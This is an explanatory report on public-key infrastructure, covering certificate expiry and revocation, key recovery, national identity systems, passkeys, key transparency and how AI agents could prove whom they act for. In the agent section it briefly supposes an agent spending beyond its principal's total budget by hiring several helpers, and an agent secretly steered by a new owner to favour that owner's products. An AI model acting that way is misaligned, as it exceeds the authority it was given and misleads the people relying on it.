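Let's Encrypt switched off OCSP on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who was visiting which website, but it could have done so by accident, or a government could have forced it to.

The industry is also making certificates expire sooner, so that less depends on cancelling them. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where authorities and browser makers set common rules, decided to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the limits as 200 days from 15 March 2026, which has already taken effect, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. By 2029, authorities will also have to recheck that an applicant controls a web address if their last check is more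 than 10 days old.

If a thief steals a key at a random moment, a 398-day certificate has 199 days left on average, and a 47-day certificate has about 24. Expiry works even if the relying party never hears about the theft, because its software only compares the expiry date with its own clock. But expiry stops the thief only if the holder also makes a new key at each renewal. Öndarö and colleagues found that some holders of email certificates apparently keep the old key. The thief can then use the stolen key with the new certificate, since certificates are public.

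Software can take many actions in even 24 days. Suppose an agent acts ten times a second and a thief has copied its key. If shops refresh their revocation list once a day, the thief can take up to 864,000 actions after the authority cancels the certificate (10 × 86,400 seconds). If the agent uses a credential that expires after five minutes, the thief can take at most 3,000 actions once the issuer stops renewing it. With a new 47-day certificate and no revocation check, the thief can take up to about 40.6 million actions.

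These figures leave out the time before anyone notices the theft. If Larkspur takes two hours to notice, the thief gets another 72,000 actions under any of these arrangements, provided that the stolen key also lets the thief renew the five-minute credential. With very short lifetimes, quick detection therefore matters more than further cuts. (Cancelling the authority that Marta gave her agent is a separate task, because the key may be perfectly safe when she changes her mind.)

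Short lifetimes also make everyone depend on the issuer staying online. An agent with five-minute credentials needs 288 a day, so an operator with 10,000 agents needs 2.88 million a day, or about 33 a second. If the issuer is offline for more than five minutes, all 10,000 agents stop. A website that renews a 47-day certificate after 30 days has 17 days to deal with an outage. Clocks also have to agree, since a shop whose clock is six minutes fast would refuse every five-minute credential.

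The issuer's own key also becomes harder to protect. *Key Management and Certificates* suggests keeping a valuable, rarely used key on a laptop locked in a bank vault, which is impossible if the key has to sign 33 credentials a second. Like Kerberos, the login system that Davis preferred for ordinary users, the system depends on a central server that is always running.

### Getting a key back, and who else might

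Someone who has lost a key cannot use it to sign a request to cancel it. PGP had users prepare the cancellation in advance, a step that confused even the more successful participants in Whitten and Tygar's test. In most other systems, the holder needs a second way to prove who they are, and a thief may be able to use that too.

The simplest precaution is a backup copy, but each copy is another thing to steal. An owner can reduce this risk by splitting the key into shares and giving them to, say, five friends, any two of whom can restore it. The software treats the key as a number, marks it on the vertical axis of a graph, and draws a random straight line through the mark. Each friend gets a different point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the key. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three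 friends, the software uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

Requiring more friends to recover a key lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk of loss. Suppose each of the five friends has a 10 per cent chance of losing their share and a 10 per cent chance of giving it to an impostor. If recovery takes three friends, the owner has a 0.9 per cent chance of losing the key for good, and an impostor has the same chance of getting it. If recovery takes two, the owner's risk falls to about 0.05 per cent, but the impostor's chance rises to about 8 per cent. These figures are invented and treat the friends as independent, but a story that fools one of them may well fool the others. *Key Management and Certificates* says that people almost never use key shares, because the idea is impossible to explain to users and making a new key is easier.

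A new key is useful only if others accept it as belonging to the same person or company. The holder usually has to go back to the authority, which checks their identity again, revokes the old certificate and issues a new one. This helps people who lose their keys, but a thief can try to trick the authority's staff into replacing a key by using false documents or a hijacked email account. Protecting the key therefore doesn't keep an identity secure if any way of replacing it is easy to abuse.

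Reputation makes such a theft more profitable. A thief who persuades the authority to certify a new key for Larkspur also takes over its record of 4,000 orders, so shops will trust the thief. A marketplace could limit the size of orders for a few days after each change of key, which would give Larkspur time to object. But the limit would also slow down honest operators who change their keys often, as they should.

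### A flaw in 750,000 identity cards

Estonia had to replace keys on a national scale in 2017. Its identity cards contain a chip with private keys, which people use to log in to services and sign documents. Many of the chips, made by the German company Infineon, had generated keys with a hidden pattern. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed how to use the pattern to calculate a private key from the public one. For keys of the length used on the cards, this would take less than 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 cores.

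The flaw affected about 750,000 cards. The researchers warned Estonia at the end of August, and the government told the public on 5 September. Officials closed the public directory of card certificates because an attacker needs the public key to begin. Cancelling the certificates at once would have cut people off from services they used every day, so the government left them valid while engineers prepared a replacement, and suspended them on 3 November.

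Holders had until the end of March 2018 to update their cards, online or at a police office, and get keys based on a different algorithm. The cards remained valid as physical documents throughout.

Estonia could do this because the state knew which cards had the flaw and who held them, it had offices where people could prove their identity in person, and the chips already supported a second algorithm. Few open systems have all of these. Estonia still had to accept some risk that an attacker would forge a citizen's signature during the two months of preparation.

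### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found

A similar problem arose in December 2026 for keys across the internet. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency mentioned discoveries by AI companies in its announcement, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces in part.

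Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

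Many modern signatures use elliptic curves, and P-256 is one of the most common. The NSA told operators to look for 256-bit curves but did not flag the larger curve P-384 or RSA, an older algorithm. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), an outside analysis, concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the NSA had already recommended P-384 and long RSA keys before the discoveries. The next day, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, and Hurst accepted that this supported Valsorda's reading.

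Nobody outside the companies, and the governments and firms they have briefed, knows how much an attack would cost. Chrome will still accept P-256 keys that belong to individual websites. Garrett points out in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that an attacker who breaks an authority's key can impersonate any website, while breaking a website's key exposes only that site. Chrome's rule is therefore consistent with an attack being possible but expensive.

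If Larkspur's key uses a suspect curve, the company should replace it soon, even if nobody else has ever had access to it. But the joint statement gives no reason to think that anyone has forged Larkspur's signature, or that every certificate needs revoking today. A new key won't protect messages that the old one was meant to keep secret if an eavesdropper has already recorded them.

Replacing the holders' keys is also not enough. An attacker who can calculate an authority's private key can forge a certificate for Larkspur, even after Larkspur has switched, as long as a shop still accepts the weak algorithm. Valsorda notes that signatures become secure only when the checker no longer trusts any vulnerable authority key. A revocation list cannot solve this, because the authority signs the list too, and the attacker could forge that signature.

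For websites, most of this work will happen unnoticed. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys and found that about 23 per cent of all unexpired website certificates depended on them. Nearly all of those website certificates will expire before Chrome's deadline, so their owners will get replacements at an ordinary renewal. Short lifetimes help with a broken algorithm as well as with a stolen key. This first step only moves authorities to stronger versions of the older algorithms. Post-quantum certificates are to follow, and Google expects authorities to offer them very early in 2027.

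Hardware is harder to change. Companies often keep a computer's identifying key in a security chip, and Garrett says most such chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA. RSA is much slower for signing, which matters if the chip has to sign every request. Moving to a stronger key stored on disk could reduce security, because a virus could copy it. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so if breaking P-256 costs more than that, the weaker key in the chip may still be safer than the stronger one on disk.

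Ordinary accounts on the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains also use a 256-bit curve, which Garrett thinks could be affected if the weakness extends beyond P-256 and its relatives. Hours after the NSA's announcement, money in four bitcoin accounts that had been inactive for almost 17 years was moved to newer types of address. An agent in the ERC-8004 registry belongs to whoever controls the account that holds its token. If an attacker calculated that account's key, no authority could check the rightful owner's identity and return the agent. The owner would have to transfer the token to a safer kind of account before the attacker took both the token and every rating the agent had earned.

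## Where do people use keys successfully, and what made the difference?

Most adults in Sweden use a key pair every day without having to manage it. BankID, an electronic identity run by the country's banks, lets them log in, pay and sign contracts, usually from a phone. In 2024, about 8.6 million people used BankID 7.6 billion times, an average of about 2.4 times a day each.

Several other systems have given keys to millions of people. They differ in who checks identity and in how people regain access after losing a phone, card or PIN.

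| System | Who checks identity | Where the private key is | Who restores access | Why people use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity card | The police | On the card's chip | The police | The card is compulsory, and nearly every service accepts it |
| Swedish BankID | The holder's bank | Usually on a phone | The bank | Payments, banking and tax returns |
| US military access card | The military, in person | On the card's chip | The issuing office | Staff need it to log in to their computers |
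| Passkeys | Nobody | On the user's devices | The company that syncs them, or the website | Logging in is quicker than with a password |
| WhatsApp | Nobody; a text message confirms the phone number | On the phone | Whoever controls the phone number | Friends and family use it |

### Estonia's card

Citizens living in Estonia must have an identity card from the age of 15. *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025), an overview from RIA, the state's information system authority, describes how the card works. Its chip holds one key pair for logging in and another for signing documents, each with its own PIN. To use either key pair, the holder puts the card in a reader attached to a computer and types the matching PIN.

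The police check each person's identity before issuing a card. Each certificate also contains the holder's national identification number, which normally stays the same for life and distinguishes the holder from others with the same name. The number is public, and knowing it doesn't give anyone access to anything. Some countries would find this hard to copy. Hungary's constitutional court ruled in 1991 that a universal personal number was unconstitutional, mainly because officials could use it to combine a citizen's records without the citizen's knowledge.

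Making the card compulsory also helped the system get started, because websites could count on their customers having one. A ministry official quoted in Biometric Update's *Estonia navigates future of ID cards, digital identity and digital wallets* credits the requirement with creating the necessary "critical mass". Companies need no permit to accept the card and do not have to check identities themselves.

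But people can own a card and never use its chip. RIA attributes the general adoption of digital identity largely to European payment rules, which capped transfers approved with a password or printed code card at such low amounts that these methods became impractical. This gave people who wanted to bank online a strong reason to use their keys.

Many Estonians now use a phone instead of their ID card. Mobile-ID stores the private keys on a SIM card. Smart-ID, a private service, splits each private key between the phone and a server, which together produce a signature without combining the two parts. In September 2026, *Implementation of ID-card*, on the official help site ID.ee, listed 1,381,647 cards, 794,607 Smart-ID accounts in Estonia and 217,291 Mobile-IDs. In its review *2025* (2026), SK ID Solutions, which runs Smart-ID, reports almost 100 million transactions a month across the three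 Baltic states.

Cardholders who lose a card can phone to have its certificates cancelled, and those who forget their PINs can order new ones from the police. Cardholders can also use an existing card to set up Smart-ID. RIA advises people to have more than one kind of digital identity in case one fails, as many cards did after the chip flaw of 2017.

Even when the key is hidden, a fraudster can start a login and persuade the key's holder by telephone to approve it. The state changed its login pages in February 2026 to make this harder, according to RIA's *Smart-ID+ introduced on 26 February for more secure login to state e-services* (2026). Users now scan a constantly changing code on the screen or open the app from the page, which ties the approval to a login on their own device.

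### BankID and the military card

Sweden achieved similar results without a compulsory card. A BankID requires a Swedish identity number and an account at a participating bank, according to the software company SBS. Banks already had to verify their customers' identities, and they benefited directly when those customers could log in and approve payments safely. This avoided the mismatch Lopez and colleagues described, in which one party pays for a certificate and another benefits.

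Biometric Update's *Can BankID spread its footprint outside of the Nordics* attributes BankID's growth to online tax returns, payments between individuals and the decline of cash. Public services account for less than a tenth of transactions. By 2023, 99.4 per cent of registered Swedes aged 18 to 67 had a BankID. BankID also reports that users increased by about 12 per cent between 2019 and 2023, while uses increased by 73 per cent, from 4.1 billion to 7.1 billion. Most of the growth in use therefore came from people using it more often. Denmark's national login, MitID, is also popular, and 96 per cent of its users say it is easy to use.

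BankID is one of the world's most heavily used identity systems, and its success has made Sweden dependent on it. *Payments Report 2025* (2025), from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, argues that a state alternative would make society more resilient if BankID stopped working in a crisis. People without a suitable bank account also need another option. The government planned to launch a state electronic identity, Sverige-ID, on 1 December 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden to launch government eID in December 2026*. It is meant to reach the highest of the EU's trust levels, which no Swedish electronic identity, including BankID, had reached when the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) came out.

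The US military's Common Access Card belongs to the kind of closed system in which Clarke expected PKI to work. Service members, civilian employees and many contractors collect the card in person from an office that checks their documents against personnel records. They need it and a PIN to log in to their work computers, so most use it every working day. The office can unlock a blocked card or issue a new one. The military keeps copies of the keys that decrypt email, so that staff can still read old messages after getting a new card, but it keeps no copies of signing keys.

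### How a passkey works

A passkey is a key pair that a phone or computer creates for one account on one website. If Marta opens an account on a bookshop's website, her phone creates the pair, keeps the private key and sends the bookshop the public one.

When Marta returns, the bookshop sends her phone a random number. She approves the login with her fingerprint, face or PIN, and the phone signs the number together with the bookshop's web address. The bookshop checks the signature with the public key it stored. Because the number is different each time, a thief cannot reuse an old signature. If a fraudster lures her to a copy of the bookshop at another address, her phone has no passkey for that address, so it doesn't sign.

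This design avoids most of the problems of personal certificates. The bookshop only needs to know that the person logging in is the one who opened the account, so no authority has to establish which Marta she is. Each website gets a different public key, so two websites cannot compare keys to link her accounts. Only one website uses each passkey, so Marta can cancel it by deleting it from her account there, and nobody needs a revocation list.

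A website can also offer passkeys without waiting for others, because Apple, Google and Microsoft have built the software into their devices and browsers. But Marta cannot use a passkey to prove to a stranger who she is, and her browser still needs the website's certificate to confirm it has reached the right address.

The main drawback of passkeys is that they depend on another account. A key stored on only one phone would be lost with the phone, so Apple, Google and other companies copy passkeys between a user's devices in encrypted form. If Marta loses access to her Apple or Google account, she may lose her passkeys for every website. She could keep spare passkeys with another company or on a small hardware device, but then she would again have keys to manage. Most websites also let users who are locked out regain access by email, but an attacker who controls the email account can use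 this to get around the passkey.

Google said in October 2024 that 800 million of its accounts used passkeys and that people had signed in with them more than 2.5 billion times in two years. That is only about three sign-ins per account, partly because people stay logged in for months. The figures show that many people can use a passkey, but they don't show that those people could manage without a password.

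### Messaging and key transparency

WhatsApp, which passed three billion monthly users in 2025, has encrypted messages by default since 2016. The app creates the keys when someone installs it and sends the public ones to the company's server, where other people's apps fetch them. Someone who loses a phone can install the app on a new one, confirm the same number by text message and get new keys. Old messages are lost unless there is a backup.

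Users therefore rely on the company to give out the right keys. If the server gave Marta a false key for her friend Jonas, whoever held the matching private key could read what she sent him. Marta and Jonas could compare a code on their screens to rule this out, but few people do. Key transparency, which WhatsApp and Apple both introduced in 2023, automates most of this check.

The company arranges all users' public keys in a tree. It hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any key changes the root. When Marta's app requests Jonas's key, the server must also send the hashes needed to recalculate the root from that key. In a balanced tree with three billion entries, this takes about 32 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.

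Jonas's app can look up his own entry and check that the key is correct. The server could deceive Marta without Jonas noticing only by showing them two different trees, which would have different roots. Outside auditors can catch this by publishing the roots they receive, so anyone can check that everyone sees the same tree.

The method doesn't prevent false keys, and it detects them only if somebody checks. It also doesn't help if a thief takes over Jonas's phone number, because the company will then record the thief's key as Jonas's new key.

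### A signing key that lasts minutes

Sigstore, which Python's developers considered as a replacement for PGP, uses a similar public record for signed software. The programmer logs in with an ordinary account, such as Google or GitHub. The signing tool creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority with proof of the login. The authority issues a certificate that ties the key to the account and expires after ten minutes.

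The tool then signs the file, enters the signature in a transparency log and discards the private key. Anyone who downloads the file can check that the certificate names the right account and that the log recorded the signature before the certificate expired. The programmer has no private key to back up, renew or revoke.

The programmer still has to protect the login, because a thief who takes over the account can sign files too. The false signatures would appear in the log, but only someone looking for them would notice. The person downloading the file also needs to know which account should have signed it. PyPI, where hardly any files had signatures in 2023, started accepting Sigstore-based signatures in 2024. Its standard tool for publishing from GitHub can add them automatically, so programmers don't have to decide to sign each release.

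### Cards and apps that few people used

Germany has issued identity cards with a chip for online identification since 2010. As in Estonia, the state checks identity and the chip protects the key. But in the eGovernment Monitor, an annual survey, only 14 per cent of respondents in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2024 had used the online function.

For years, holders had to opt in to the function, and there were few places to use it. People who seldom need a PIN tend to forget it, which makes central recovery expensive. In 2022 the government began posting free replacement PINs, but it stopped at the end of 2023 because of the cost.

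Estonia has had less success with letting people show their identity documents on a phone, a function it added to its state app in July 2025. Biometric Update's *Estonia has many digital service delivery lessons for Germany* reports that the app had only 52,000 downloads early that month and that businesses did not have to accept it. A year later, ERR News' *State app's identity verification function struggles to attract users* reported that the function still had few users. The state's information system authority said that wider use would take time. Estonians already had experience with digital identity, but that was evidently not enough to get many of them to use the function when they could show a plastic card instead.

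### Why Europe's wallet is late

The EU's Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app for storing official documents, such as identity cards, driving licences and education records, and proving facts from them. Every member state is supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three countries had delivered a wallet and the other 24 would miss the deadline.

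In the latest and more pessimistic report, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2 December 2026), a senior Latvian official says that practically no country will be on time. The two reports may differ on whether an app counts before it has been certified.

Unfinished rules are one cause of the delay. The European Commission is still working on the certification requirements, and Latvia is still preparing its own regulations and buying the software. Earlier in 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency said that nobody had certified a wallet and it expected no security standard for wallets by the end of the year. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026) also reports that, in late 2025, test participants' systems passed 74 per cent of 570 tests with one another but only 44 per cent of 101 tests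 with the EU's reference software.

Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners, according to Reuters' *Wildberger* (2026). In September, Leisegang's *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“* (2026) reported that security problems could still postpone the launch, but the date had not changed when IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026) appeared in late November. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

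This evidence doesn't show whether people will want the wallet, which is optional, as BankID was. According to a report on the 2025 tests, "services and attestations create value" and the wallet only makes them possible. Banks, telecoms companies and large online platforms will have to accept it from about a year after the deadline, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. This requirement could give people a reason to install the app, whereas Estonia gave people cards first and the services followed.

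### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not already obtained one from the same issuer, but unlike a national identity system, it does not show which person. DiResta, who helped propose these credentials in 2024, explains them in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website, so websites cannot combine their records. A review site could limit each person to one rating per product without learning anyone's name. This arrangement is close to the once-only name that Friedman and Resnick described in 2001.

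The issuer has to make sure nobody enrols twice. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb. World converts each iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person gets a World ID. By spring 2025 World had enrolled about 12 million people.

The comparison has to be extremely accurate because each newcomer is checked against everyone already enrolled. Suppose the codes of two different people match once in a billion comparisons, which is an invented figure. About 1.2 per cent of honest newcomers would then be refused with 12 million people enrolled, and about 63 per cent with a billion. A stricter matching rule would refuse fewer honest people but let more people enrol twice.

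Other issuers check government documents, and so depend on the state again, or ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. DiResta notes that vouching protects privacy best but is hard to expand and can exclude isolated people. Each issuer also applies the limit separately, so a website that accepts credentials from three issuers may admit the same person three times.

No method of enrolment stops people from renting out their credentials. Traders were already selling World accounts in 2023. World has since added a check that compares the user's face with a picture taken at enrolment. This can stop a buyer from using someone else's account, but it can't stop a holder from approving requests for a fee. Still, having to rent credentials makes a Sybil attack more expensive. If each credential costs 20 euros to rent, fifty false reviewers would cost 1,000 euros, compared with about a dollar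 for fifty paid reviews on Base. That would deter someone selling cheap phone cases, but perhaps not someone planning a large fraud.

Biometrics are also disputed. People cannot replace their irises after a leak, and some people have no eyes to scan. DiResta points to India's identity system, Aadhaar, where failed biometric checks have reportedly kept people from receiving food rations. World says it deletes the images and splits the encrypted codes among several organisations. Even so, Kenya suspended enrolment in 2023, Spain ordered a halt in 2024, and Brazil barred World from paying people for scans in 2025. Such payments, usually in World's own digital currency, make the enrolment figures poor evidence of demand for the credential.

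### Does success follow a pattern?

The successful systems suggest that people adopt keys when the software hides them, somebody else can restore access, and the key is needed for something they already want to do. The evidence is strongest for the last condition. Germany's and Estonia's cards have similar chips and state support, but Estonians had many more reasons to use theirs. The Estonian app is similar evidence from within one country. However, these comparisons are not experiments, and the countries also differ in size, trust in government and how many public services are online.

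Hiding the key seems helpful but not essential. Estonia's card required a reader, special software and two PINs, and people used it anyway. Most logins to Estonian state services now go through Smart-ID, which suggests that people prefer an easier method when they have one. Many programmers also create and store their own SSH keys, which let them log in to remote computers, because their work depends on it. They have colleagues to help them, and the owner of the computer can replace a lost key.

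A central service can also restore a user's account without restoring the key. Nobody at WhatsApp can recover a lost private key, but people rarely mind because they can keep their number and get a new key. This kind of recovery is much harder when the key controls something valuable, as it does with digital currency. Millions of people hold such keys even though no authority can replace them, so a strong enough motive can overcome the lack of recovery. Some have permanently lost their money by losing the key, and many others leave their coins with an exchange, which holds the keys and lets them log in with a password.

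## How can an agent prove whom it acts for, and do the old obstacles return?

A passkey shows a website that a returning customer is the person who opened the account, and a certificate shows who runs the website. When an unfamiliar agent orders a train ticket, the train company needs to know whether a particular customer told the agent to buy it, which neither a passkey nor a certificate shows. The customer and each agent involved can show this by signing statements that form a chain from the customer to the order.

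### One grant and two agents

Suppose Marta lets Larkspur's agent spend up to 200 euros on train tickets from Brussels to Vienna. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how she could grant this permission with three tokens, or signed digital statements. The design builds on OAuth, which lets people give one online service access to their account at another without sharing a password, and on OpenID Connect, which adds a way to confirm who has logged in.

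Marta logs in to her account provider, which issues a token identifying her. She registers the agent there, and a second token describes it. She then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and lists what the agent may do, when that permission expires and where a seller can check whether she has withdrawn it.

Larkspur's agent buys a ticket from Brussels to Cologne for 60 euros. It finds no good fare for the rest of the journey, so it hires an agent run by another company, Farebird, which specialises in night trains. Farebird's agent gets a narrower grant and places an order.

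| | Marta's grant to Larkspur's agent | Larkspur's grant to Farebird's agent | Farebird's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train tickets from Brussels to Vienna | One ticket from Cologne to Vienna | Cologne to Vienna, Thursday night |
| Amount | Up to 200 euros | Up to 120 euros | 110 euros |
| Time limit | Friday, 18:00 | Wednesday, 12:00 | Sent on Tuesday, 15:20 |
| Passing it on | Allowed once | Not allowed | |
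| Signing key | Marta's | Larkspur's agent's | Farebird's agent's |

The train company works back from the order. It checks that Farebird's key signed the order, that Larkspur's grant names Farebird's key, that Larkspur's key signed that grant, and that Marta's grant names Larkspur's key. It then checks Marta's signature and asks her account provider to confirm the token that identifies her. It must also check that neither grant has expired, that Marta has not withdrawn hers, and that Larkspur did not grant more permissions than it had. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, would require checking the entire chain and confirming that no step adds permissions.

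The agents' signatures matter because every order includes a grant, so many companies will end up with copies. Many OAuth tokens today work like cash because anyone who holds one can use it, as the identity consultant Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. If a grant names the agent's public key, someone who copies the grant from the train company's records can't use it without the matching private key.

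If Marta cancels her trip on Tuesday morning, she withdraws her grant, and Farebird's agent loses its authority too, even though she may never have heard of Farebird. The train company finds out that the agent has lost its authority only if it checks the status of Marta's grant as well as Larkspur's.

### Why narrower grants can still overspend

Making each grant smaller than the one before it does not limit total spending. Larkspur's agent could hire three helpers and let each spend 120 euros, which is less than Marta's grant allows but adds up to 360 euros. Two train companies could also each accept a 110-euro order under the same grant, since neither can see the other's sale.

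Somebody therefore has to keep a running total, most obviously whoever pays out Marta's money. South and colleagues recommend leaving card details with a booking service that enforces a spending limit, instead of giving the agent a card number and telling it to stick to a budget. A limit set by Marta's bank would cover all the agent's purchases, not just those made through one booking service.

The way an agent narrows a grant also affects who can track it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* compares two methods. In the first, the agent asks a central server for a token with narrower permissions to give its helper. The server can record every handover and refuse further ones after Marta withdraws the grant, but each request takes time and fails if the server is down. In the second, the token's format lets the agent add restrictions without contacting anybody. This is faster and works between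 companies that share no server, but there is no clear way to tell agents further along the chain that Marta has withdrawn the grant.

No train company can yet rely on a chain like this one. Ordinary OAuth is designed for a person to be present to give consent, and it covers one handover, from a user to a single piece of software. The April 2026 survey *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to a person.

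### What the main designs tie an agent to

The existing designs differ in what they connect an agent to: a domain name, an account, a legal entity or a person's approval.

Web Bot Auth, the scheme in Meunier and Major's draft, uses domain names. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Cloudflare had already begun accepting Web Bot Auth signatures for its list of verified bots in July 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's traffic and advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default.

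The signature identifies the agent's operator, which may not be the customer the agent acts for. Amazon's service for running agents signs all its browser traffic with its own key, so a shop can tell that a request came from the service but not which customer sent it. Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for its customers.

Agent Name Service also starts from a domain name and adds certificates and a transparency log. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, supports it with an example that resembles the Larkspur problem. A supplier buys the agent that a company uses to choose among suppliers, keeps its name, and nudges it towards the supplier's own products. Sine writes that the service would let the company check whether the agent's owner or software had changed. The service's record would help only if the new owner had to report the purchase.

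Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard. Sine also writes that the service would confirm what agents are authorised to do. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes a narrower service that establishes identity and leaves each application to decide what an agent may do. Developers can run a reference version, but the specifications are still drafts.

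Account-based designs are the largest group. They include South and colleagues' tokens and AIMS, a framework from WIMSE, an IETF working group on the identity of programs that run across several systems. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, also lists two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth.

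*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, covers a narrower case, agents that act on their own behalf rather than for a user like Marta. A company would configure its server once to trust a platform that hosts agents. Each agent on the platform could then present its own identifier, which the platform never reuses, without an administrator having to set up the agent. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

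The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) is developing KYA-OS, a framework that needs no shared account provider. Its agents use identifiers that work across organisations and carry their permissions as signed credentials. Early demonstrations included purchases in which the seller could check the agent, the buyer and the permission, according to *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026).

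Companies can be identified by the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that financial regulators use to tell firms apart. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees it, has added a digital version, the vLEI. *AGTP-LEI* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes a chain in which GLEIF accredits issuers, the issuers give credentials to companies, and further credentials cover people who hold particular roles in those companies. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a GLEIF working paper, proposes extending the chain to software with "Agent Mandate Credentials". Its two pilots, for paying suppliers and for buying data, are still concepts.

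Payment schemes concentrate on the customer's approval. In Google's AP2 protocol, announced in 2025, a customer signs a mandate that either confirms a particular purchase or sets rules for the agent's later purchases. The payment could use the same technique as a passkey, which follows standards from an industry group called the FIDO Alliance. Marta's phone would show the amount and the seller, and sign both when she gave her fingerprint. Her signature is the best evidence that she wanted a particular ticket, but she has to be available when the agent finds it. Visa and Mastercard both built their schemes on Web Bot Auth, and GLEIF reports that both have been processing live payments by agents since December 2025.

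| What the agent is tied to | In use in late 2026 | Draft, proposal or specification |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Web Bot Auth signatures | The Web Bot Auth standard; Agent Name Service |
| Account | Ordinary OAuth, with one handover | South and colleagues' tokens; AIMS; both AAuths; Workload Authorization Grant |
| Legal entity | vLEI credentials for companies and their staff | Agent Mandate Credentials |
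| Person's approval | Visa's and Mastercard's agent payments | AP2 |

Except for the payment schemes, which cover only payments, the designs in use prove less about the customer's instructions than about anything else. Standards bodies are still working out what the other designs should do. When the IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, two groups held a joint session on whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). Another session considered whether to start work on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. Its agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions because participants first had to agree on the scope.

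In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced a joint effort to identify agents and the users behind them. The effort will go to the IETF. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the other members. NIST has also begun work on agent identity. Its August post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), argues that agents need a strong identity foundation but does not set a standard.

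### What software takes over and what it leaves to the principal

Software takes over most of the tasks that PGP users failed at. Larkspur's servers can create a key every morning, register it, and delete the old one, and they do not lose passphrases or encrypt messages with the wrong key. Marta never sees this work, but she still has to enrol, understand what authority she is granting, and withdraw it when she changes her mind.

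Enrolment is easier than it was in the 1990s because nearly everyone already has an online account. But South and colleagues want the user to sign the delegation token personally. Taken literally, this means every customer would need a private signing key, which the sellers of personal certificates failed to achieve. Marta's phone could hold the key, as it does for passkeys. Alternatively, her account provider could sign on her behalf after she logged in. The train company would then rely on the provider's statement that she agreed, which is weaker evidence but requires nothing new from her. In either case she depends on the account, and if she is locked out, she may be unable to withdraw a grant that is still active.

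The grant also has to match what Marta meant. People give instructions such as "get me to Vienna cheaply, but nothing too early", which a train company's software cannot enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into exact rules for the user to review. In their example, a user lets an agent work on one project's folders but not on the financial ones, and the model lists the folders concerned. Marta would have to notice anything missing from the rules. If they set a price and a departure time but don't cover refunds, she may approve them and end up with a ticket she can't return.

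An agent could instead ask its user before each purchase, but people tire of being asked. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a user with dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day. At five seconds each, a thousand requests would take 83 minutes, so users would start to approve them without reading.

That paper argues the point without measuring it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That rate is consistent with reflexive approval, but it would also be high if most requests were reasonable. A better test would mix some harmful requests in with the others and count how many people approved them.

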